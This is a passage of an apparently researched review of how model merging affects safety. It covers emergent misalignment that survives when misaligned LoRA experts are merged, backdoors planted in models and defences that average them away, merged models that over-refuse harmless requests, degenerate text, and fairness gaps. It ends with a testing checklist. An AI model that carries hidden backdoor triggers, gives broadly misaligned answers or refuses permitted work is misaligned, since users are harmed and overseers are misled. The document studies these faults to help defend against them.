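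Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged four of these experts in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. All four were LoRA adapters. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. The merges used the formula

merged change = (1 − λ) × misaligned expert's change + λ × partner's change

where λ is the partner's share. To measure broad harm, Zhou and Rodolà asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for and how to make money quickly. A language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below a threshold for alignment.

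The first experiment merged the medical expert with the financial one, and the second merged a misaligned expert with a harmless adapter trained on an unrelated task. The table shows how much of the broad harm remained, as a percentage of a baseline rate. The baseline is the misaligned expert's own rate when it was merged with the harmless adapter, and the rate on a straight line between the two experts' separate rates when both were misaligned.

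| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned experts preserved 83% to 96% of their broad harm at every mixing ratio, even though one was trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice. When a misaligned expert was merged in equal parts with a harmless one, almost none of the broad harm remained.

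At λ = 0.4, the merge with the harmless partner still contains 60% of the misaligned expert's change but no more than 10% of its broad harm. The loss of refusals seems to fade more slowly. In the SkillSafe-Bench experiments, a merge weight of 0.4 on the uncensored Qwen expert still produced about a third of that expert's added harm, whereas Zhou and Rodolà found no broad harm left when the misaligned expert had the same weight (λ = 0.6). This comparison is rough because the SkillSafe-Bench merges had no second expert and were evaluated with a different test.

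### Why different training data can produce the same harm

Studies of these models' internals help explain why two misaligned experts preserve each other's broad harm. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a finding that training on different narrow datasets shifts models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) in nearly the same direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced this shift to particular attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every misaligned model.

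The direction may already exist before the harmful training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers removed a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to the activations of a model without the harmful training made it broadly misaligned, and adding them more strongly increased the effect.

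If the medical and financial experts both push the model's activations in the same direction, half of one push plus half of the other makes a full push, so the broad harm survives. Merging either one with a harmless expert leaves only half a push, which may be too weak to change most answers. This would explain both patterns in the table, but Zhou and Rodolà didn't measure activations in their merged models.

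People who merge public experts can't assume that experts from unrelated fields have unrelated flaws. Merging a medical expert with a financial expert won't remove broad misalignment if both have it. Zhou and Rodolà give no figures for how much of the narrow medical or financial harm remained in these merges.

### Broad harm fades before narrow harm

Zhou and Rodolà then compared how quickly a harmless partner removes the two kinds of harm. They scaled the partner's changes to the same size as the misaligned expert's in each part of the model, so that λ was comparable across partners. To measure narrow harm, they used versions of the eight questions set in the expert's field, such as one in which a financial adviser asks how to make money quickly.

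On the Qwen medical expert, the gap between the two harms grew from 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1 to 27 points at λ = 0.4, where the merged model retained 10% of the broad harm and 37% of the narrow harm. Across the four experts and seven values of λ, the narrow harm was significantly more persistent than the broad harm in 22 of 28 cases, and the reverse was never true. Adding two more partners for the Llama experts, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, brought the total to 44 of 56, again with no reversals.

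The gap between how much broad harm and how much narrow harm survived was much smaller for some experts than for others. When merged with random weight changes at λ = 0.25, the Qwen medical expert kept 38% of its broad harm and 67% of its narrow harm, but the Qwen financial expert kept 87% and 88%. The financial experts generally needed more dilution before either kind of harm declined.

A general safety check can therefore be falsely reassuring. Someone who merges the medical expert at λ = 0.4 and asks only general questions will find a tenth of the original problem, while over a third of it remains on medical questions. This risk is greatest in the middle of the range. At an equal mix, both harms had almost disappeared with every merging method that Zhou and Rodolà tried. But people who merge an expert for its skill will often want to give it more than half the weight, and at those weights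 more of the medical harm remains than of the general harm.

### Is the remaining harm really narrow?

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they diluted the training data instead of the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

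GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the prompt asked for each answer in the form of a code template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. After further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, some answers to prompts that resembled code were still misaligned. In all these cases the remaining harm was broad, but it appeared only when something in the prompt resembled the training data.

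This suggests another possible explanation for the merging results: what Zhou and Rodolà call the trained harm may partly be the same broad misalignment, which still appears in medical settings. Their medical questions are more about wishes, boredom and money in those settings than about treatment. Testing the merged models on ordinary requests for medical advice would help to separate the two explanations. Under either one, a merged model needs safety tests in every expert's field, because general questions will miss some of the harm.

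### Which weight changes carry the harm

If many tiny weight changes carried the broad harm, any merging method that drops small changes would remove it. Zhou and Rodolà tested this on unmerged misaligned experts by deleting some of each expert's weight changes. They kept either the largest changes or the same number chosen at random.

| Changes kept | Qwen: broad | Qwen: narrow | Llama: broad | Llama: narrow |
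| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest 50% | 88% | 94% | 87% | 99% |
| Largest 25% | 74% | 86% | 57% | 80% |
| Random 75% | 48% | 67% | 36% | 59% |
| Random 50% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Random 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved most of both harms, while keeping a random quarter preserved almost none of either. Trimming small changes is therefore a poor way to make a misaligned expert safe.

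The narrow harm survived random deletion better than the broad harm in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the weight changes kept, about 30% of the narrow harm remained on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad harm. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the expert stores the narrow harm more redundantly: several groups of weight changes can each produce some of it, so deleting one group removes less of it. Because this experiment involved no partner, the difference must come from the expert itself.

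Another possible explanation, besides redundancy, is that the narrow harm needs less total change to appear, since the question already resembles the training data. Deleting half the changes at random roughly halves their total effect unless one enlarges the rest to compensate, which Zhou and Rodolà don't mention doing. DARE does enlarge the remaining changes, and in their results it preserved both harms about as well as plain linear merging did. This suggests that the overall strength of the change matters more than exactly which changes survive.

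### How the merging method and the partner affect dilution

Zhou and Rodolà compared five merging methods. Each cell in the table shows the share of broad harm that remained, followed by the share of narrow harm. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest changes before merging.

| Method | Qwen, λ = 0.1 | Qwen, λ = 0.25 | Llama, λ = 0.1 | Llama, λ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 85% / 85% | 36% / 57% | 63% / 82% | 25% / 53% |
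| DARE | 86% / 85% | 50% / 66% | 71% / 87% | 38% / 60% |
| Magnitude pruning | 76% / 82% | 37% / 57% | 70% / 87% | 20% / 41% |
| TIES | 48% / 66% | 19% / 44% | 39% / 65% | 20% / 29% |
| DARE and TIES | 55% / 73% | 25% / 48% | 37% / 73% | 15% / 36% |

TIES removed more of both the broad and the narrow harm than linear merging at every mix. It also removed more of what the expert had learned directly. That was harmful here, but a useful skill might fade in the same way, so this result doesn't make TIES a good safety tool. Giving the harmless partner a larger share in a linear merge has nearly the same effect as TIES. On Qwen, TIES at λ = 0.2 left 26% of the broad harm and 50% of the narrow harm, while linear merging at λ = 0.3 left 34% and 50%.

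DARE usually preserved as much broad harm as linear merging, or slightly more. This contradicts a suggestion in Song and Zheng's survey that DARE's random dropping can reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour.

The choice of partner adapter can matter far more than the merging method. When Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters at their natural sizes, a strongly aligned retrieval adapter removed both the narrow and the broad harm with only a 10% share of the merge. A mathematics adapter merged the same way had no such effect, and the narrow harm again outlasted the broad one.

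They attribute the retrieval adapter's effect to how strongly it realigns the model. The size of its changes may also have contributed. The partner's influence relative to the misaligned expert's is roughly

λ × partner's size / ((1 − λ) × misaligned expert's size)

so at λ = 0.1, a partner with changes nine times as large would have as much influence as an equally large partner at λ = 0.5. Zhou and Rodolà don't report the sizes. In their matched experiments, a retrieval adapter diluted the harms gradually, as the other partners did, which suggests that size played some part. Either way, the result shows that a small share of the right partner can be enough, though not how much of the other expert's useful skill would survive it.

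All of these experiments merged LoRA adapters. Merging entire models also changes parts that the adapters don't, such as the word embeddings, so the two harms might fade in a different order. The scores depend on an automatic judge, but a second model from another developer agreed well with it on 621 answers (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and one person who rated 62 answers agreed with it on 90% of them. Changing the judge's thresholds never reversed the order of the two harms. The medical results are somewhat stronger evidence than the financial ones, because Zhou and Rodolà had to write the financial questions themselves.

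### Traits that neither expert has

In a separate experiment, Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging can produce a trait that is weak in both experts but strong in a model trained on both kinds of data. They used activation oracles, adapters that answer questions about another model's activations. One expert had learned to classify activations and the other to answer questions about a model's instructions. The trait was the ability to discover a word that another model had learned to conceal. None of the adapters had been trained to discover such words.

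On Qwen3-8B, the adapter trained on both kinds of data found 23.7% of the secret words, while neither expert found more than 9.5%. Merges of the two experts found 6.2% to 12.6%. Merging probably fell short because joint training changes the weights in ways that neither expert's training does. Even the best weighted sum of the two experts' changes reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained adapter's change, measured by squared size. Choosing separate merge weights for each part of the model raised this to only 40%.

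The part missing from the best weighted sum found no secret words when used alone. But as Zhou and Rodolà added it back, accuracy rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. If harmful traits behave the same way, merging should be less likely than joint training to create traits that depend on combining two kinds of data. That's a lot to infer from a single ability, and the result doesn't rule out other new faults.

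### Deliberately planted faults

Emergent misalignment is usually an accident of training, but an expert may also contain a fault that someone planted. This fault, called a backdoor, makes the model give the answer the attacker wants only when the input contains a particular signal. Ordinary tests rarely include the signal, so they usually miss the backdoor.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging as a remedy in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They worked mainly with BERT classifiers and five kinds of planted fault. For each of four tasks, they averaged the weights of one clean model and five faulty ones, each with a different fault. The table shows how often models gave the attacker's answer to inputs with the signal, averaged over the five faults. A clean model also sometimes gives that answer by mistake, so its rate is roughly the best one can expect.

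| Task | Faulty models | Merged model | Clean model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| Offensive language | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Matching questions to answers | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

The merged models came close to the clean ones on three of the tasks and were about 11 points worse on the fourth. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs was at most about a percentage point below the faulty models' average, and sometimes above it. The method needs no training data or knowledge of the fault, so it is practical for people who download public models.

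Averaging worked much less well with only two models. On film reviews, averaging one faulty model with one clean model left attack rates between 34.7% and 66.1%, depending on the fault. Averaging the five faulty models without a clean one left rates between 4.0% and 48.6%, and the rate was lower for every fault. Adding several models with different faults therefore reduced each fault more than adding one clean model, as one would expect if averaging mainly reduces traits that only a minority of the models have.

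The partners' training also mattered. When the faulty model had trained for nine epochs and a single clean partner for only three, the attack rate was 67.3%, significantly higher than for other combinations of training lengths. Longer training probably makes the faulty model's changes larger, so more of them remain after averaging. A single partner trained on a different review dataset lowered the attack rate for one fault only to 99.5%, but three such partners together lowered it to 13.1%.

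A few tests on language models that write text gave encouraging results. In one, merging with one clean model lowered the rate at which a faulty model produced a planted phrase from 98.5% to 2.0%. In another, merging lowered the rate of wrongly positive classifications from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model. The first merged model was still less capable than the clean one, scoring 55.5 against 61.8 on a word-prediction test, so someone who already has a clean model for the same purpose would need a good reason to add the faulty one.

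### When planted faults survive

Averaging is less reliable when the models do different tasks. Arora and colleagues' method requires all the models to have the same kind of output. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) studied merges of experts for different tasks and found that the merged model can inherit a planted fault and that the fault can also transfer within the model. The other experts may have learned nothing that counteracts the fault.

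Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* that two models are often too few to dilute a fault. They averaged a faulty RoBERTa-large classifier with a clean one, and on film reviews the attack rate for four kinds of fault ranged from 5.5% to 43.3%. They proposed instead taking each component whole from one model or the other, arranged to separate components that might carry the fault together. This lowered the rate for one fault from 39.3% to 12.2% but made little difference for two of the others.

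Results for TIES differ across studies. Arora and colleagues found that it did about as well as averaging, with average attack rates of 22.8% and 23.1% on film reviews. Li and colleagues found that it did worse, leaving the fault at 69.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging. But TIES removed more emergent misalignment than linear merging did. One possible reason for these differences is that plain averaging of two models halves a change that only one of them has, while the original version of TIES can keep it at full size. The mixing weights in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments may have prevented TIES from doing so. People should therefore test the version and settings they plan to use, since the method's name alone is a poor guide to how much harm it will remove.

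Li and colleagues also tested four models, made up of two pairs that each shared a planted fault. Averaging all four gave exactly the same attack rates as averaging two. They take this as evidence that a shared fault resists dilution, but the rates may match because each pair is two copies of one model, which would make the average of all four identical to the average of the two originals. A better test would use models that acquired the same fault in separate training runs. The emergent misalignment results come closer to this, because the two experts had learned from different data.

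Two methods avoid relying on whatever partner models are available. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean partner on a small amount of trusted data and merges it with the faulty language model. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging, because if one model makes a word 1 + δ times as likely and another leaves it unchanged, averaging their predictions still makes the word 1 + δ/2 times as likely. It instead has the models write new training answers together, using rules that favour only what they agree on, and trains a fresh model on those answers. This method assumes that more of the models have learned the useful skill than have learned any one fault. Two broadly misaligned experts would break that assumption, because they would agree on the harm as well as the skill.

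## Faults that appear when sound experts are merged

A merged model can be faulty even if none of its experts is unsafe or biased. Contamination requires an expert that already has the flaw, but merging itself can make a model fail at something that one or all of its experts did well. In a harmless example with the planted shortcuts, Zaman and colleagues averaged two models that both did well on the same shortcut test, and the averages did worse than either model.

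The two kinds of fault need different remedies, so it helps to run every test on the experts as well as on the merged model. If an expert also fails, one can replace it or lower its merge weight. If the experts all pass, the better options are other merge weights, another merging method or further training after the merge. Bravo-Bravo and colleagues used a comparison of this kind in speech recognition. For speakers who belong to two groups, they computed

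penalty = merged pair's error rate − lower of the two experts' error rates

A positive penalty means one of the experts serves these speakers better than the merged model. The same subtraction works for harmful-response rates.

Merging sound models often does little damage. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged a chat model with an instruction-tuned model in each of three families. The merged models complied with 1.9% of harmful requests for Llama 2, 3.1% for Llama 3 and 24.0% for Mistral. Each rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate for one of the original models. However, they showed that someone can make experts that pass safety checks separately but fail them once merged.

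Small losses of ability are more common. Hitit and colleagues merged public Llama 3B experts by adding their task vectors. Only 20% of the two-expert combinations beat the base model, while all combinations of six or more experts did.

### A grader merged with a refuser

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged, with equal weights, two experts that ought to complement each other. Both were copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. One was trained on about 9,000 examples to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3. The other was trained on about 262,000 examples to refuse adversarial requests, which use tricks such as role-play to get around a model's refusals.

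| Model | Grading accuracy | Adversarial requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

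Merging left refusal almost intact but caused grading to collapse. The midpoint between the two experts' scores was 38.9% for grading and 44.4% for refusal. Almost all the merged scores lie between the experts' scores, so a merged model can satisfy the bound that Zaman and colleagues proposed and still be useless for one of its two tasks.

The DARE-TIES merge can't grade, and it refuses 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the base model. Someone who measured only refusals would have picked it as the best.

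The grading scores are below the roughly 25% that random guessing among four grades would achieve. The merged models probably gave no grade in many cases, perhaps because they refused to answer. If so, merging may have weakened their tendency to answer with a grade more than their ability to tell mild harm from severe harm. Comparing the probabilities that a merged model assigns to the four grades would help to show whether this happened. In practice, the distinction hardly matters to a moderation team that needs grades to decide which messages a person should review.

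### Does the size of the changes explain the collapse?

The two experts' changes don't cancel each other. The cosine similarity between the task vectors is 0.011, which makes them almost perpendicular. Choudhary and colleagues instead blame a difference in size, because the refusal vector is four to five times as large in every layer. When one adds perpendicular vectors of sizes 1 and r, the larger one accounts for

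r² / (1 + r²)

of the squared size of the sum. With r between 4 and 5, refusal training makes up 94% to 96% of the merged change.

Vectors that are perpendicular overall can still have opposite signs at many individual weights, so the sign step in TIES further favors the larger vector. TIES kept the refusal expert's sign in 73.5% of these conflicts.

This explanation is incomplete for linear merging, because equal weights halve both vectors whatever their sizes. Half of the large refusal change might still cause refusals, while half of the small grading change might be too little to produce grades. The refusal change might also disrupt grading directly. Testing the grading vector alone at half strength would distinguish between these possibilities.

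*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) offers some independent support for the idea that size matters, since it attributes part of the loss from merging LoRA adapters to differences in magnitude. Its method improved merges by nearly 2% on Llama-3-8B and by more than 1% on Qwen-14B, which are small gains compared with a loss of 64 points in grading.

Choudhary and colleagues also retrained the refusal expert on only 9,000 examples, as many as the grading expert had seen, and repeated the merges. If the difference in the amount of data had caused the whole problem, grading accuracy should have recovered. Instead, it fell slightly with linear merging and SLERP, to 10.5%, and from 0.6% to 0.4% with TIES. It rose only with DARE-TIES, from 0.8% to 20.0%. That was still low, and the merged model refused only 29.2% of adversarial requests, about as many as the base model.

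The researchers treat this as causal support for the size account, which seems too strong a conclusion when three of the four methods didn't recover. The rerun is also an imperfect test, because the new refusal expert was weaker on its own (77.0%, down from 88.0%) and the researchers report how many of its largest changes disappeared, but not the new ratio of sizes. They suggest scaling the two original vectors to equal size before merging, which would be a better test.

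The grading expert needed 76 of 104 attention heads. Every merged model still relied on 49% to 65% of those 76, even though it could barely grade. Checking which parts of an expert remain in use therefore doesn't show whether its skill has survived.

These results all come from merging one pair of experts with equal weights, using a very small model. A lower weight on the refusal expert might have preserved more grading. Training each expert partly on the other's data might also help, as it did for mathematics and coding in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

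### Degenerate text behind good scores

A merged model may also loop, repeat itself or stop making sense although its experts write normally. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found these faults when they merged models to suit different human preferences. They used sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three merging methods: TIES, DARE-TIES and task arithmetic, which adds scaled task vectors. Some merges interpolated between two models, and others extrapolated past one model in the direction away from the other. The text could degenerate in places even when overall performance appeared to improve.

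An average score can easily hide these faults. For example, if raters score answers out of ten, a merge might improve 95 of 100 answers by one point each but turn the other five, which used to score seven, into gibberish that scores zero. The average would still rise by 0.6 points.

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured a severe case in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* when they merged two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, one specialised in mathematics and one in science. The table includes AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. SCF-RKL is their own method.

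| Model | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | BBH | Average of ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics expert | 74.6% | 95.4% | 48.2% | 64.5% |
| Science expert | 78.0% | 96.0% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 77.5% | 26.6% | 75.3% | 57.9% |
| TIES | 74.4% | 24.4% | 57.4% | 55.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 76.2% | 27.4% | 73.3% | 58.2% |
| SCF-RKL | 77.0% | 95.2% | 70.3% | 65.3% |

Both experts solve almost all of GSM8K's school problems, but the standard merges solve only about a quarter. A loss of mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation, because the merged models do as well as the experts on the much harder AIME problems. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to repetition, which rose from about 1% to nearly 100% of GSM8K answers. Testing only on AIME would have missed this fault, as would testing only on BBH, where results mostly improved.

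Merges of two 14-billion-parameter models showed a milder version of this fault. Models merged with the standard methods solved 71% to 73% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with about 93% for the experts. Given several attempts at each problem, they solved 96% to 97% at least once, almost the same as the experts, so they still had the skill but used it less reliably.

Lin and colleagues applied the rival methods with standard settings, so lower merge weights might have avoided some of the damage. Their Llama-3-8B results are harder to interpret. DARE-TIES scores 50.1% on GSM8K with one attempt but only 5.7% when one correct answer in several attempts is enough. This is impossible, so they seem to have mixed up some of the methods' labels.

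SCF-RKL copies each weight from one model or the other instead of blending them. It starts with one expert and, in each layer, replaces the minority of weights that score highest on a combined measure of size and statistical difference. Repetition stayed at 0.2%. This is encouraging, although a merge that takes most of its weights from one expert is less likely to develop faults, and its average score was less than a point above the better expert's. I would put little trust in the method's mathematical guarantee against repetition, because the proof treats the model's weights as if they were the probabilities of its next words.

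Merging can also help. When Lin and colleagues used SCF-RKL to merge a reasoning model with a safety-trained one, the merged model scored higher than both on all seven safety tests.

Broken text can also distort safety scores. In *LED-Merging*, Ma and colleagues show how a merged model responded when asked how to make a poison. The model printed a long set of standard instructions about being helpful and harmless, then apologised for not understanding. A judge could easily count this as a refusal, though the model had failed to follow the prompt at all. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) raises the related concern that people may rely on unstable merged models because their outputs seem better.

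### Fair parts in an unfair system

Combining fair components can also produce an unfair system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved this for systems of several classifiers in *Fairness Under Composition*. The following example is one of theirs, with banks added to make it concrete.

Two banks use the same rule to approve loans. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of approval. Half of group A has high qualifications and is always approved, while the other half has low qualifications and a 50% chance. Each bank therefore approves 75% of each group. But applicants need only one loan, and they can apply to both banks.

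| Applicants | Approved by one bank | Approved by at least one of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group B | 0.75 | 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 |
| Group A, high qualifications | 1 | 1 |
| Group A, low qualifications | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 |
| Group A, average | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The gap between the groups grows from zero to 6.25 percentage points, although each bank on its own treats them equally on average. Dwork and Ilvento consider this gap partly a technicality, because individual applicants' chances have moved closer together.

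Combining fair systems can also produce unfair results when two tasks compete for the same person. Suppose an advert for household goods takes priority over a job advert. If the household goods advertiser bids with probability p and the employer bids with probability q, a person sees the job advert with probability (1 − p) × q. If two people are equally qualified for the job, both with q = 0.8, but p is 0.5 for one and 0.1 for the other, they see the job advert 40% and 72% of the time. A merged model that refuses some messages and grades the rest could have a similar problem. If it refuses more often when a message mentions a certain group, it will grade a smaller share of those messages, even if the original grader was fair.

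These proofs don't apply directly to merged weights, because Dwork and Ilvento combine the decisions of separate classifiers by a known rule, whereas merging produces a single new network with no such rule. But averaging weights can have the same effect. Suppose one classifier flags a comment if its insult score is above 6, and another does so if its threat score is above 6. Half the comments about group X score 10 on both, and the rest score 0 on both. Half the comments about group Y score 10 for insults and 0 for threats, and the rest score the reverse. Each classifier flags half the comments about each group, but averaging their weights produces a classifier that flags a comment if the mean of its two scores is above 6, so it flags half the comments about X and none about Y.

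Each classifier flags half the comments about group X and half the comments about group Y, so both have a demographic parity difference of zero. Averaging their weights gives a classifier that flags a comment if the mean of the two scores is above 6. It still flags half the comments about X, but it flags none about Y because their mean score is always 5. Averaging weights can therefore create a disparity that neither classifier had, though this example doesn't show that it is common.

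Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues cite Dwork and Ilvento as a reason to expect unpredictable shifts from adding the task vectors of different groups. Their own results were mixed when they added one group's vector at a time, which is consistent with this expectation.

### What to test on the merged model

It makes sense to start with text quality, because broken text can distort every other score.

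1. Check long answers for repetition and incoherence, and read the worst ones instead of relying on the average. Include easy tasks that every expert can do, since the 32-billion-parameter merges failed on those.
2. Ask harmful questions in each expert's field as well as general ones, because narrow harm can outlast broad harm. Use plenty of them. A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts could still have a true rate of about 1%.
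3. If an expert was meant to grade or rank, test whether the merged model still does so. Count refusals and invalid answers separately from wrong grades.
4. Measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, especially ones that sound sensitive, and compare the result with the base model's.
5. Compute error rates and decision rates for each group, including people who belong to two groups. A lower average error doesn't guarantee smaller gaps.
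6. Try deliberate attempts to get around refusals. Ma and colleagues, who built SkillSafe-Bench, point out that earlier work on safe merging relied on fixed prompts.

Developers should run these tests on prompts they did not use to choose the merge weights, since a search can favour a merge that happens to do well on those prompts. They also need to repeat the tests whenever they change the weights or train the merged model further.
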